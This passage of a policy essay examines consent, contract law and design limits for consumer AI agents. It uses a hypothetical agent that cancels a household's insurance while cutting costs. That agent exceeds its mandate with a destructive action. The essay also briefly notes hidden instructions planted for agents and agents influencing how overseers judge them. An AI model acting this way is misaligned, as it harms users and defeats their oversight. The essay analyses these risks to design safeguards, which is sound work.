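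The high rate for arbitration in California may no longer be a good guide to class actions. In AT&T v. Concepcion (2011), a couple paid $30.22 in tax on a phone advertised as free, and AT&T's contract barred them from joining a class action. California's courts treated many such clauses as unconscionable. The US Supreme Court held that the Federal Arbitration Act, which favours arbitration, overrode that rule. Under OpenAI's terms, the same Act governs the arbitration clause. A user with a $90 complaint may therefore have to pursue it alone, which few people would bother to do.

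*Consumer Protection and the Illusory Promise of the Unconscionability Defense*, an essay co-written by Takhshid, argues that consumers lose because they plead the wrong doctrine. Traditional unconscionability deals with outliers whose terms are so unjust that enforcing them would shock the conscience. An ordinary liability waiver rarely meets that standard because every company uses one. The essay proposes that courts ask instead whether a standard form should be able to end their oversight of a risky business. California's Supreme Court did something like this in Tunkl v. Regents (1963), when it refused on public-interest grounds to enforce a release that a hospital had required from a patient. This approach suits AI agents better, since the objection to the cap is mainly that it applies to everyone. But a court might not consider software that looks for cheaper electricity an essential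 service, as it would a hospital.

### Harm that appears after the contract

Under section 2-302, a court judges fairness as of the day the parties made the contract. When the household accepted the developer's terms, its insurance was in force and the pipe was sound, so the developer would say the household is complaining about bad luck.

That objection is weaker than it seems, because a court can assess a risk before any harm occurs. In Williams, the harm also came years after the first contract, when the customer missed her payments, but the clause had put that risk on her from the start. A judge can likewise ask whether it was fair, on the day of acceptance, to give the household nearly all the risk of the agent's mistakes.

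The EU's Court of Justice took this approach in Andriciuc (2017). Romanian borrowers who earned lei had taken out loans in Swiss francs, and the franc then rose sharply. The court held that judges must assess a loan term as of the date of the contract, taking into account what the bank could have known then about later risks. It recognised that an imbalance may appear only while the contract is running.

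A harder problem is that the product changes. Someone who opened a ChatGPT account to get help with homework may now have an agent that can spend money. OpenAI promises at least 30 days' notice of changes to its terms that materially harm users, and tells anyone who disagrees to stop using the service. A court could treat each change to the terms as a new agreement and judge its fairness as of that date. But a model can also start behaving differently with no change to the terms, and then the court has no later date from which to judge fairness.

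### Banning unfair terms in advance

A judge who strikes out a cap does not tell the developer what to build. *Sliding Scales of Justice* reports that after Kho, a law firm advised employers to translate their agreements, use legible type and give workers more time to read. So these decisions do change behaviour, but this advice was only about how employers presented their agreements. A developer that reacted in the same way would make its consent screen clearer without stopping its agent from cancelling users' insurance.

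Cherry would make unfair terms more expensive by letting people sue companies that use them. Cherry's main example is a man whose wife died of an allergic reaction after eating at a restaurant in a Disney resort. Disney argued that he had to arbitrate his claim because he had once signed up for a free trial of its streaming service, and it withdrew the argument only after a public outcry. Boliek would have state legislatures direct courts to apply unconscionability to digital contracts. Both proposals still depend mostly on a user going to court after something has gone wrong.

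The EU's 1993 directive on unfair terms in consumer contracts can apply earlier. A term the parties did not individually negotiate is unfair if, contrary to good faith, it causes a significant imbalance to the consumer's detriment. An unfair term does not bind the consumer. An annex lists terms that may be unfair, including ones that inappropriately limit a consumer's rights when the business performs badly. The list is only a guide, but some countries ban some of the listed terms outright. National courts must look for unfair terms even if the consumer has not raised the point.

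The directive is more useful against a standard cap than American unconscionability for two reasons. Consumer organisations can ask a court to stop a company using a term before anyone has lost money. Courts also generally cannot replace an unfair term with a milder one, so a developer whose $100 cap is unfair loses the cap altogether. This gives developers a reason to write a reasonable cap from the start.

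The directive exempts the main subject matter of the contract and the price, provided that they are in plain language. A developer might argue that broad power to act is what it sells, but a liability cap is harder to describe that way. Because the directive regulates what companies write in their contracts, it would not require an agent to ask before cancelling an insurance policy.

### The household's agreement with its developer

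Suppose the household pays $20 a month under terms like OpenAI's. In California, it could point to the $240 liability cap and to a form contract it had no chance to negotiate. The developer would reply that it let the household opt out of arbitration, that the household could have withheld access to the insurance account, and that cheap software almost always comes with a cap. The household would probably lose. Its chances would improve considerably if the developer's records showed that the agent had been cancelling other people's insurance and that the developer had kept quiet, because that would be evidence of unfair surprise.

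A Canadian court would not need that evidence, only to find that the bargain was unequal and improvident. But OpenAI's arbitration takes place by video or in the user's county, which is much easier to reach than the arbitration Heller faced. The household would have its best chance in the EU.

Even if a court refused to enforce the cap, that alone would not get the household the $18,000, because unconscionability is a defence against a term and does not create a claim. The household would still have to show that the developer had broken a duty, for instance by supplying a service that fell below the legal standard. If the terms also provided the service "as is", the household would have to defeat that clause as well.

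### The energy contract

The household's plea against the energy supplier is much weaker. The contract saves money for a household that keeps it. The exit fee is unwelcome but far less harsh than an interest rate ten times the normal level, and a supplier that buys energy in advance has a reason to charge one. The supplier also put no pressure on anyone.

Using an agent makes the procedural argument even harder to make. A person can say that nobody reads 30 pages of terms on an energy website, but software can read them in seconds. The supplier could fairly answer that the customer's agent was better able to read the terms than most customers are.

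That answer would fail if the supplier had designed its website to mislead software, for example by showing the fee only in an image that agents tend to skip, or by including hidden instructions to ignore it. A court would then have good evidence of deception, and under California's sliding scale it could strike out even a fairly ordinary fee.

The insurance cancellation does not fit the doctrine. The agent ended a contract without making a new one, so a court has no harsh terms to strike out. The household could challenge only the insurer's rule that a request from a logged-in account counts as the customer's own, and that rule mostly benefits customers, who would otherwise have to telephone to change their address.

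## The view that some open-ended mandates cannot be valid consent

Whether the household consented to losing its insurance is partly an ethical question, and a court could strike out every unfair term in the household's agreement with its developer without answering it. Consent makes it permissible to do something that would otherwise wrong a person. As Singh (2022) points out in *Consent as a Foundation for Responsible Autonomy*, it separates a guest from an invader. On the strictest view of open-ended mandates, the instruction "cut our costs by 10 percent" could not make an act permissible if the household had never imagined that act.

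### How much a person must understand

Philosophers usually hold that consent is valid only if the person is capable of deciding, decides voluntarily and understands what they are agreeing to. The members of the household are competent adults and nobody threatened them, so whether their consent is valid depends on whether they understood what they were agreeing to.

Some philosophers hold that valid consent requires understanding the act's nature, purpose, risks and benefits, as well as the alternatives. Millum and Bromwich (2018), in *Understanding, Communication, and Consent*, require people to understand only that they are giving consent, how to give or refuse it, and what they are being asked to permit. A doctor must still take reasonable steps to explain the rest, but the consent can be valid even if the patient doesn't understand the explanation.

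Dougherty (2020), in *Informed Consent, Disclosure, and Understanding*, argues for an intermediate view. Suppose a medic finds a refugee trapped under rubble, and they share no language. The medic can gesture an offer to pull the refugee out, but cannot explain that this carries a 50 percent risk of paralysis or that engineers could do it safely later. The refugee gives a thumbs-up. Dougherty thinks this is not valid consent because the refugee doesn't know about the main risk or the alternatives, even though the medic has done nothing wrong. The medic has to act in the refugee's best interests instead.

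Ignorance of the details is less serious. Someone who knows that an operation has a large chance of minor side effects can accept them without knowing what they are. On Dougherty's view, the person needs to know roughly how likely and how bad the outcomes could be. This test is hard for an open-ended mandate to meet. The household knew that its agent would change something about its bills but had no idea whether a mistake would cost $40 or $18,000.

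Dougherty also discusses consent to a surprise. Taylor asks to do something to Cameron without saying what it is, and Cameron agrees. If Taylor then punches Cameron, Cameron can reasonably complain of not having had this in mind. Cameron's consent was valid but didn't cover punches. *The Scope of Consent* (Dougherty 2021) argues that the range of acts a person permits depends on certain evidence about how to interpret their consent.

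The household could therefore complain that its mandate was never valid, in which case the agent had no permission even to cancel the unused subscription. Or it could complain that the mandate was valid but did not cover the insurance. The second complaint is easier to believe and requires no special theory about AI.

### The case for the strict view

A good argument for the strict view comes from the way consent works. O'Neill (2001), in *Informed Consent and Genetic Information*, points out that people always consent to something under a description, and that their consent does not automatically extend to its consequences or its more specific aspects. A patient may agree to an operation without agreeing to a likely result they did not foresee. In the same way, the household agreed to lower costs, but cancelling the insurance was a more specific way to lower them, so the act is not justified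 just because it fitted the household's words.

The other part of the case is about power. Unlike a patient who agrees to a particular operation, a patient who lets a doctor do whatever the doctor thinks best has chosen only who will decide. Bioethicists usually disapprove of such carte blanche, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent*. An open-ended mandate looks similar, because the household gave its agent power over its bank account, energy supply and insurance without choosing any of the acts that followed.

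The argument about descriptions would also rule out ordinary consent, since nobody who agrees to an injection agrees to the exact angle of the needle. Manson and O'Neill (2007), in *Rethinking Informed Consent in Bioethics*, argue that consent cannot be fully specific, and that more specific consent is not always ethically better. They see consent as a waiver of particular protections for a particular purpose. The household plausibly waived its protection against someone meddling with its accounts for the purpose of saving money, but it is much less plausible that it waived its protection against someone exposing its home to an uninsured loss.

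The argument about power still holds despite this reply, because it requires the principal to keep some control over how the gaps are filled, not to have every detail in advance. Medical researchers have faced this problem for decades.

### Consent to studies that nobody has planned

A biobank stores blood, tissue and data for research, much of which nobody has thought of when the donor signs. *'It is an entrustment'*, an article on biobanks in sub-Saharan Africa, distinguishes several kinds of consent. Specific consent covers one immediate study and excludes any unforeseen later research. Broad consent also covers future research, under a system of governance. Blanket consent places no restrictions on future use. Most biobanks now use some version of broad consent, according to *Broad consent for biobanks is best*.

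The Common Rule, the main US regulation on federally funded research with human subjects, has allowed broad consent since its revised version took effect in 2018. It applies to storing identifiable samples and data and using them in later studies. Donors must receive a general description of the types of research, with enough information that a reasonable person would expect their consent to cover the studies eventually done. The form must also state:

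- what material researchers might use, and whether they might share it
- how long they may keep and use it, which can be indefinitely
- the foreseeable risks, and that taking part is voluntary
- that donors will not hear about particular studies, some of which they might have refused, unless the researchers plan to tell them.

If someone refuses broad consent, an ethics board cannot later waive the need for it and let researchers use that person's identifiable samples anyway.

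Critics say that broad consent is not real consent, because consent has to rest on specific information. *Ethics and biobanks* replies that this objection assumes what it sets out to prove. If many studies carry about the same risks and benefits, general information about them may be all a donor needs. Broad consent also has limits, so agreeing to medical research does not let the police or immigration authorities use the sample.

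Another defence is that donors consent to how the biobank is governed and not to each study. *Consent, ethics and genetic biobanks* acknowledges that this means giving up individual control and trusting a governing group. It reports an argument that this arrangement can still respect autonomy if people deliberate before joining, and it says the governing committee should include participants.

The public seems to think that consent can be more or less valid. In *Public attitudes towards consent for the donation of surplus frozen eggs* (2026), participants used a seven-point scale to rate a woman's consent to donating her eggs to research. The average rating was 6.5 when she had received specific information, 5.8 when the information was broad and 4.9 when she had received none. Popular opinion suggests that broad consent is not just a legal fiction, though it can't settle the ethical question.

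The defence of broad consent is harder to apply to an AI agent. A donor whose blood goes to a cancer study and then to a diabetes study runs much the same risk both times, mainly that private data will leak. The risks from the household's agent vary more, since it might drop a subscription or leave the house uninsured, so the user learns little about the danger from general information about "managing your bills". Biobanks also have committees to oversee what researchers do. The closest equivalent for a consumer agent is checking software such as Meta's Sentinel, which comes from the company that sells the agent.

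### When the agent is far more capable than the principal

A principal may see everything an agent does and still be unable to judge it, like the start-up founder in Kolt's example. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (Rost, 2026) considers a superintelligent AI with a limited role in government. In Rost's account, delegation works when the principal can monitor the agent, assess its performance and take back its power. Legislators can do this with a central bank. They may not understand its models, but they can see whether it meets its inflation target, and they can replace its leaders.

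A large enough gap in ability between principal and agent would undermine monitoring, assessment and revocation. A principal who can't tell good work from bad gains little from watching and doesn't know when to step in. The agent might also be able to influence the measures the principal uses to judge it. Better tools could reveal hidden reasoning, but they would not help if people could not follow that reasoning once they saw it.

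Rost's argument does not apply to the household's problem with the insurance. The household lacked information, but any adult can understand the risk of an uninsured house. The argument will matter more as agents take on work that their principals could not do themselves.

People often deal with such gaps by judging experts on their results. That works well for frequent, visible outcomes, such as a monthly bill, but badly for rare disasters. An agent that cancels the insurance will have an excellent record until a pipe leaks and the damage isn't covered.

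In *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) oppose building such agents, and their conclusion does not depend on whether users consent. They define a fully autonomous agent as one that can write and run its own code beyond predefined constraints. They examined 14 values, including safety, privacy and accuracy, using research papers, product descriptions and news reports, and concluded that risks to people grow as users give up control. They accept that more autonomy can make an agent more helpful and efficient, but they find no clear benefit in full autonomy and prefer systems that people can still partly control. They cite a false alarm in 1980, when computers wrongly showed more than 2,000 Soviet missiles heading for North America and people discovered the error by checking other warning systems.

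Mitchell and colleagues survey possible harms but do not measure how often they occur. Their dividing line also does little to protect the household. An agent that can only use existing tools, in any order, counts as semi-autonomous on their scale, and it could still have cancelled the insurance on a website. The household's risk depended much more on which accounts the agent could access. But Mitchell and colleagues are right to consider people other than the user. An agent with access to a user's messages could expose friends' secrets, and the user cannot consent to that on the friends' behalf.

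### Why people can trust surgeons and fund managers

The obvious reply to the strict view is that people regularly delegate decisions they cannot foresee. A surgeon makes decisions during an operation, and a fund manager may make thousands of trades that investors know nothing about. Few people think the patient or the investor has failed to consent.

Those arrangements have features that make up for the lack of foresight.

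| | Known purpose | Duties | Recourse | Power to revoke |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surgeon | A named operation | Professional care | Negligence claim, loss of licence | Until the anaesthetic |
| Trustee | The terms of the trust | Loyalty and prudence | A court can order repayment | Often none, but a court can remove the trustee |
| Fund manager | A stated investment strategy | Set by law and contract | Regulator or lawsuit, but not for ordinary losses | Investors can usually sell |
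| Consumer AI agent | A goal, often a few words long | None of its own | Claim against the developer, usually capped | At any time, for future acts |

The purpose also limits what the helper may do. In Mohr v. Williams (1905), a patient agreed to an operation on her right ear. While she was unconscious, the surgeon found that her left ear was in worse condition and operated on that one instead. The operation went well, but the Minnesota Supreme Court held that he had no right to perform it without her consent.

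The strongest reason to treat a mandate to an AI agent as valid consent is that the user can revoke it. The household could disconnect its agent at any moment, whereas a patient under anaesthetic cannot stop the surgeon. Dougherty argues that a refusal can count even when the person understands too little to give consent. If a user says "stop" without knowing what the agent is doing, the agent should stop.

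But people use this power only if they know something is wrong. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (Jenkins, Kitkowska and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop of 30 experts and lists what effective oversight requires: the power to intervene, access to the relevant facts, the authority to act and procedures to follow. It notes that a supervisor may see only an agent's final output, when the important event happened several steps earlier. The household had the power and authority to stop its agent but lacked access to the relevant facts.

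The agent compares worst with surgeons and fund managers on duties and recourse. Software cannot owe loyalty, and under terms like OpenAI's, the developer's liability might be capped at $240. This weakens the comparison, but it doesn't show that open-ended mandates must be invalid. If a developer accepted real duties and paid for its agent's serious mistakes, a household could reasonably trust the agent even if it could foresee the agent's actions no better than it can now.

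### Surrogate decision-makers

A patient can also appoint a relative to make medical decisions if the patient loses capacity. This usually happens years before anyone knows what those decisions will be. The relative is supposed to choose what the patient would have chosen or, if that is unknown, what is best for the patient. Doctors can challenge a choice that looks wrong, and a court can overrule it.

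A 2006 review by Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler found that surrogates predicted patients' treatment preferences correctly only 68 percent of the time. An AI agent that has read years of a user's messages might do better than a spouse. But people accept surrogates mainly because the patient can no longer answer. If a competent patient refuses a treatment, a doctor may not give it because an algorithm predicts that the patient will be glad of it later. The household was awake and reachable by phone, so even a good prediction of its wishes was a poor substitute for asking about something as serious as its insurance.

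Some people also agree in advance to join research after they lose capacity, for example because of dementia, although nobody can describe the future studies to them. *Advance research directives* suggests separating the validity of consent from how much the patient understands. That helps people who will have no later chance to decide, but the household had such a chance.

### Acts that nobody else can perform

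The law does not let people delegate some choices. In England and Wales, the Mental Capacity Act 2005 does not allow anyone to make decisions about marriage or voting for a person who lacks capacity. Someone with a power of attorney generally cannot make the principal's will, although a court can make one for a person who has lost capacity.

Other people can sometimes carry out these acts. British voters can appoint a proxy to cast their vote, Montana lets some couples marry with stand-ins at the ceremony, and a will can be valid if someone else signs it in its maker's presence and at their direction. The stand-in is meant to carry out a choice the person has already made. An AI agent that filled in a will form as its user dictated would be doing something similar, but an agent that decided who should inherit would not.

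The reasons for these rules differ. If people could hand over their votes for good, someone could collect them and gain far more than an equal say. A marriage would lose much of its point if the spouses had not chosen each other. A will takes effect when its maker can no longer object to it. Home insurance is not a personal choice in the same sense, since a policy is just as useful if a broker picked it. But the worry about wills partly applies, because the household might not learn of the cancellation until it was too late to object.

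### What the household consented to

The strict view oddly implies that cancelling the unused subscription wronged the household, because the household never chose that specific action. Yet the cancellation saved $40 a month and was easy to undo. A more sensible version matches its requirements to the stakes, as medicine does. A nurse can take blood without the long explanation that a surgeon owes. On that version, the household's general instruction was enough to permit the cancellation.

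The energy contract is a closer case. A $400 exit fee is a fairly ordinary amount to risk when asking someone else to find savings, so the household probably consented to this kind of contract, unless the agent had reason to know that the household was about to move.

The household did not validly consent to losing its insurance. Its instruction, on the most natural reading, did not cover the insurance, just as agreeing to a surprise does not cover being punched. Even if the instruction did cover it, the consent would be invalid because the household knew too little about the size of the risk. The lack of valid consent doesn't restore the policy, because the insurer may have dealt with the cancellation in good faith. The moral complaint is against the developer, and its strength depends on what the developer knew. Dougherty compares a researcher who gave a patient a radium enema in 1900,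 before anyone knew the danger, with one who did so in 2000 and did not disclose the danger. A developer that knew of earlier cancellations and did not disclose them would be like the second researcher.

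## The view that developers should build limits into the mandate

The household's consent failed partly because the household did not know whether a mistake would cost $40 or $18,000. A limit on losses would have removed that uncertainty. Someone who hands a friend $50 and says "bring me something nice from the market" cannot predict what the friend will buy, but knows they can lose at most $50. If they dislike the purchase, they may regret the errand, but the friend still had their permission.

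On the bounded-mandate view, a user who cannot foresee an agent's actions can still authorise a range of outcomes if something enforces the range. Cash enforces a spending limit because it runs out, whereas an agent with the user's credit card and the instruction "don't spend more than $50" has to understand the limit and follow it. Supporters of the view therefore want ordinary software to check as many limits as possible, so that less depends on the agent's judgement. In *From Fine Print to Machine Code*, Greenwood and Stern take banking as their model, because a bank needs explicit authorisation for particular transactions, and recommend that users give agents clearly defined authority from the outset.

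### "Cut our costs by 10 percent", rewritten

The table below shows a possible bounded mandate for the household. The developer would supply most of the wording as defaults, and the household would adjust the amounts. The last column shows the source of unforeseeability that each part mainly addresses.

| Part | The household's version | What it addresses |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Lower our regular bills by up to $300 a month without leaving us less protected against large losses. If you can't reach $300, tell us. | Steps the instruction leaves out |
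| Permitted actions | Cancel entertainment subscriptions that nobody has used for 90 days. Switch energy, phone and broadband suppliers. Collect insurance quotes. | Steps the instruction leaves out |
| Excluded actions | Never cancel or reduce insurance. Never miss a debt payment. | Left-out steps, and variation between runs |
| Cap on spending | Pay no more than $100 in fees altogether. | Variation between runs |
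| Cap on possible loss | Commit us to no more than $200 in possible charges across all new contracts. | Choices the household can't judge |
| Expiry | This permission ends after 30 days. | Other people and other agents |
| Reversibility | Act alone only if we could undo the result within 14 days. | Choices the household can't judge |
| When to ask | Ask before signing a contract longer than 12 months, exceeding a cap or doing anything not listed here. Ask on our phones, not by email. | Steps the instruction leaves out |
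| Other agents | Other agents may search for you, but may not sign or cancel anything. | Other people and other agents |
| Revocation | Any adult in the household can stop all work at once. | All four sources |
| Record | Log every action and the clause that allowed it. | Choices the household can't judge |

These limits rule out some outcomes without making the agent more predictable. One run may still start with the phone contracts and another with the insurance renewal, but neither can cancel the policy. The household also has less to understand, because it can decide whether it could afford to lose $200 without knowing where energy prices are heading.

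The spending cap would not have stopped the agent from cancelling the insurance, because cancelling a policy costs nothing. The cap on possible loss comes closer to what the household cares about, but a computer can check only part of it. A payment system can find a $400 exit fee in a contract but cannot detect that a pipe might leak. The developer therefore has to turn the worry about large losses into a rule that software can check, such as a ban on cancelling insurance. Power-of-attorney statutes treat gifts similarly.

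Expiry helps when facts change after the household writes the mandate. If a household grants a permission in January and decides in March to move house, it would have to renew the permission when it expired, and might mention the move then.

The clause on other agents follows a principle in *Overlaying Governance* (Ibrahim and Li, 2026) that authority should narrow each time one agent passes work to another. If the household's agent sent another agent a list of payments to stop, it could not also give that agent the power to cancel insurance, because it would not have that power itself. The system in the paper can also attach conditions to a grant of authority, such as expiry after ten seconds, and checks them when the agent tries to act.

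Revocation has to reach those other agents too. In *Delegation Rights*, Zhang and Xu (2026) include revocability in their definition of an account holder's right to use an automated proxy. They hold that a claim to this right fails if the automation exceeds its scope, ignores a revocation or cannot be audited.

A useful record contains more than the user's click on "agree", which Kadaboina (2026) calls proof of acceptance in *Anumati*. Kadaboina once built a system that recorded this kind of proof for a consumer technology company, and people spent a median of under four seconds on the acceptance screen. An agent could also provide proof of adherence by logging, for every action, the clause it checked and its reason. Kadaboina designed this for terms that one agent accepts from another, but it would also work for a user's own limits.

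The agent writes those reasons itself, so a log may contain a tidy justification for a bad decision. The company that runs the agent might also alter the log. *Delegation Receipt Protocol for AI Agent Authorization* (Nelson, 2026), a draft proposal, partly addresses this. The user would sign the scope and time window before the agent starts, and the signed receipt would go into a log that accepts new entries but no changes to old ones.

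### What the limits cost the household

Under the rewritten mandate, the agent cancels the unused subscription and saves $40 a month. It asks the household about the energy contract because it runs for 24 months and its exit fee exceeds the $200 cap. If the household agrees, it saves $100 a month, or 3.3 percent of its spending instead of 10 percent. If the household is about to move and says no, it saves only $40 a month until the agent finds a shorter contract.

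The limits stop the household from saving the $200 monthly insurance premium, but they also preserve its coverage. Suppose that claims on the policy would be worth $140 a month to the household on average (an invented figure). Dropping the policy would then leave it $60 a month better off in the long run, and possibly ruined in a bad year, so the real cost of the exclusion is closer to $60 a month than to $200.

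The household might get some of that back by switching insurers itself. If the agent's quotes include the same cover for $170, switching saves another $30, which brings the total to $130. Questions also cost a little money, because the household loses about $6 in savings if it takes three days to answer the one about energy.

### Delegation envelopes

*Toward a Science of Intent* (Armesto and Kolb, 2026) gives a formal version of the view. It defines a "delegation envelope" as the set of actions that an agent may take without asking. Armesto and Kolb wrote the definition for institutions, but it also fits a household.

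Let K be the mandate, A the set of actions open to the agent at a given moment, and a one of those actions. The mandate sets four conditions:

- σ(a): the action is what the user asked for.
- ε(a): the action rests on information that the mandate accepts, such as current prices.
- π(a): the agent is using a permitted method.
- ι(a): the agent has the authority to take the action.

The envelope D(K) contains every action that meets all of them:

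D(K) = { a ∈ A : σ(a) ∧ ε(a) ∧ π(a) ∧ ι(a) }

In Armesto and Kolb's example, an agent rebooks a business trip after a meeting moves. It may place a hold on a fare by itself if the flight is domestic, the cabin is the same and the fare is at most $200 higher. It must use airline data less than 15 minutes old, and it may not buy the ticket without approval.

Often nobody can say for certain whether an action meets a condition, because the mandate is in ordinary language or the facts are unclear. Armesto and Kolb then require a minimum probability:

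D^α(K) = { a ∈ A : Pr[ σ(a) ∧ ε(a) ∧ π(a) ∧ ι(a) | h, K ] ≥ α(R(a)) }

The left side of the inequality is the estimated probability that the action meets all four conditions, given the mandate K and the history h of the task so far. R(a) is the action's severity score. The function α converts that score into the probability required before the agent may act, and this required probability never falls as severity rises.

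The table applies this to the household's original instruction, using invented numbers. R(a) is the largest plausible loss in dollars. The agent needs a probability of 90 percent for losses up to $100, 97 percent for losses up to $1,000 and 99.9 percent for anything larger.

| Act | σ | ε | π | ι | All four | R(a) | Needed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancel the subscription | 99% | 98% | 100% | 99% | 96% | $40 | 90% | Go ahead |
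| Sign the energy contract | 98% | 97% | 99% | 90% | 85% | $400 | 97% | Ask |
| Cancel the insurance | 40% | 95% | 99% | 50% | 19% | $250,000 | 99.9% | Do not act |

The "all four" column is the product of the four probabilities, which is correct only if the conditions are independent. For the energy contract, the agent is nearly sure that the household wants cheaper energy and that the prices are current. It is less sure that "cut our costs" gives it authority to sign for two years. Each doubt is small, but together they lower the probability to 85 percent.

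The insurance cancellation fails by a wide margin. The stakes are so high that it would fail even if the agent had badly misread the household and put the probability at 95 percent.

But that protection depends on R(a). An agent that looked only at monthly bills might score the cancellation as a $200 gain with no loss, which would lower the threshold to 90 percent. It would be safer for the developer to set severity scores for whole classes of action in advance, with canceling insurance near the top.

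A threshold of 99.9 percent is also hard to test. To be 95 percent confident that an agent makes fewer than one such mistake in 1,000, a developer would need to see about 3,000 decisions in a row without an error. It is therefore usually sensible for the agent to ask the user before a severe act.

The rewritten mandate removes most of this guesswork. Because it excludes cancelling insurance, ι is zero for that act and the agent has nothing to estimate. If the household approves the energy contract, the approval becomes part of K and removes the doubt about authority. Armesto and Kolb report no experiments, so their paper does not show how well a real agent would estimate these probabilities. They also point out that an action inside the envelope can still be wrong, because the policy behind the mandate may be bad.

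### Delegation tokens

Some limits can work even if the agent misunderstands them. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) proposes building such limits on OAuth 2.0 and OpenID Connect, the protocols that let a calendar app read someone's airline bookings without learning their password. The user signs in with an identity provider, registers the agent there and issues it a delegation token, a digital file that the user signs. The token refers to one file that identifies the user and another that identifies the agent. It can specify what the agent may do, when the permission expires, how to check whether the user has revoked it, and where to log the agent's actions. A business reads the token before it lets the agent in.

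South and colleagues distinguish limits on tasks from limits on resources, such as files, accounts and tools. They would make resource limits the basis of the mandate, because ordinary software can enforce a rule that a folder is read-only but has much more trouble determining whether a series of clicks counts as "drafting a financial report".

Users could still describe those limits in ordinary language, for example by writing that the agent can use the "projectAlpha" folders but not the financial ones. A language model would turn the sentence into formal rules, and the user would check them before they take effect. South and colleagues do not consider ordinary language reliable enough by itself, because a phrase such as "private emails" has no fixed meaning and an attacker can plant misleading instructions in something the agent reads. With formal rules in place, a misled agent still could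 not open a forbidden folder.

A token could let the household's agent read the insurance account but not change it. The insurer's computer would then reject the cancellation, whatever the agent's reasoning. This would work only if the insurer accepts such tokens and the agent does not also have the household's password.

### Signed mandates in the Agent Payments Protocol

Google announced the Agent Payments Protocol, or AP2, in September 2025. It has since donated the protocol to the FIDO Alliance, an industry body that develops standards for signing in securely. Version 0.2 covers purchases that the user approves on the spot and purchases that the agent makes alone, such as "buy these shoes for me when the price drops below $100". According to AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* and AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, a purchase of the second kind goes like this:

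1. The agent tells the user what it thinks the user wants and drafts two open mandates. The Checkout Mandate lists acceptable items and shops. The Payment Mandate sets limits on the payment.
2. A trusted screen shows both to the user, who confirms them, for example with a fingerprint. No language model may run this screen. The signed mandates name the agent's cryptographic key, so another agent cannot use them.
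3. The user leaves. When the agent finds a suitable item, the shop sends a signed statement of the order. The agent then signs closed mandates, which apply only to that order.
4. The shop checks the order against the Checkout Mandate. The company that supplies the payment details checks the Payment Mandate.
5. Both mandates produce signed receipts, which can serve as evidence in a dispute.

The checks must run in ordinary code that always gives the same answer for the same input. AP2's *Agent Authorization* explains that even well-behaved agents vary in their behaviour, so they need tighter limits than people do.

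AP2's *Payment Mandate* lists the limits a user can sign, including a range for each payment, a total budget, a frequency, a date window and a list of permitted payees. In one example, the user allows up to $200 at one shop for one hour, and the agent spends $199. The specification recommends the shortest expiry that lets the agent finish its task.

The protocol also has a sensible rule for limits that a business's software does not recognise. The software must treat them as failed, and the system can then go back to the user for direct approval. For example, if someone defined a new limit on exit fees, a supplier whose software did not recognise it would have to turn the agent away rather than ignore the limit.

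AP2 would still have done little for the household's insurance, since the cancellation involved no purchase. The underlying model allows other kinds of mandate, so insurers could agree on one for cancellations and refuse any cancellation request without it. Another gap is that the agent drafts the limits that the user signs, and the specification does not cover how the agent works out the task. The signature shows that the user approved those limits, but not that the user read them carefully or that they match what the user wanted.

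Card companies are working on something similar. EMVCo, which manages the technical specifications for EMV cards, has asked for comments on a draft framework for card payments by agents. PYMNTS's *EMVCo Framework Targets Consumer Intent in Agentic Payments* (2026) reports that the framework would let those who handle a payment see what the consumer authorised. In the World Economic Forum's *Why trust in AI agents requires open global standards* (2026), the FIDO Alliance's chief executive also calls for open standards that let others verify a person's authorisation and limits.

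If businesses can see a user's limits, the legal position also changes. An insurer that had received a signed mandate reading "never cancel insurance" could hardly deny knowing that the user did not expect a cancellation, so the user would meet the knowledge condition in Article 8 of the UN Model Law. The mandate would also give the kind of notice that treaty law requires before a state can rely on a limit to its envoy's authority.

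### What developers tell their models

Signed limits work only where some other computer checks them. Elsewhere, the agent's conduct depends largely on how its developer trained it.

Anthropic trains its Claude models using a published constitution. Under the January 2026 version, Claude should meet the standards of a good professional, which include staying within the scope of what one has been asked and authorised to do. Claude should also not take high-stakes actions on its own that its principals have prohibited or would prohibit if asked. The "would prohibit" condition covers the household's insurance quite well, since the household would certainly have said no.

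The constitution says that waiting for a person can waste a lot of time during a long task. It suggests that Claude look for ways around the delay, such as asking a question and working on something else meanwhile, or making choices that people can easily see and reverse. But it calls for special caution before a potentially destructive action, because that is when a pause is most likely to be worth the delay.

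OpenAI's equivalent document, the Model Spec, tells agents to act within an agreed scope of autonomy. The scope can cover which sub-goals an agent may pursue, what side effects it may cause and when it must check with the user. The document also asks agents to limit side effects and make them easier to reverse, for instance by backing up a file before changing it.

These rules describe how developers want a model to behave, but training does not guarantee that the model will follow them. Anthropic gives human oversight priority partly because it accepts that a model may have mistaken beliefs or flawed values. A model also has to recognise an action as destructive before it can be careful about it. That is harder with cancelling a policy on an insurer's website, which looks like ordinary paperwork, than with deleting a folder. Researchers have tested whether stating a limit changes what agents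 do, and the results affect how much a developer can leave to training.

### No list of limits is complete

One objection is that a user who cannot foresee an agent's actions, such as booking a flight to Japan for cheesecake ingredients, won't know which ones to forbid.

A mandate can avoid much of this by listing what the agent may do and requiring it to ask about the rest. South and colleagues suggest this for resources that a policy neither approves nor forbids. Ibrahim and Li agree that nobody can list every operation an agent might perform, and they would instead limit the resources it can reach. An agent with access only to a supermarket account cannot buy a plane ticket, even if nobody thought to forbid it.

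But a permitted class can still include actions the user did not foresee. Suppose the household had let the agent cancel any subscription that nobody had used for 90 days. One of them might be an online storage plan that holds ten years of family photographs, which the provider deletes a month after cancellation. Cancelling the plan would fit that clause. The reversibility clause should prevent it, but only if the agent notices that the provider will delete the files.

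A bounded mandate still needs someone to interpret it sensibly. The purpose clause helps, because a reasonable helper would not think that people who want lower bills want to lose their photographs. The limits reduce how many cases depend on this kind of judgement and make most of the remaining ones less serious. They do not remove the need for judgement, and people may write the limits badly.

### Permitted steps can add up to a forbidden result

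Armesto and Kolb prove that checking each action separately is not enough. A company may let an employee draft a payment instruction, and may let the same employee approve payments, but forbid anyone to do both for one payment. They therefore add a condition G on the whole sequence of actions, s = (a₁, …, aₖ):

D* = { s : a₁ ∈ D₁ ∧ … ∧ aₖ ∈ Dₖ ∧ G(s) }

Each action must be inside its own envelope, and the sequence of actions must satisfy G, which can include rules about order, total risk and who approves what.

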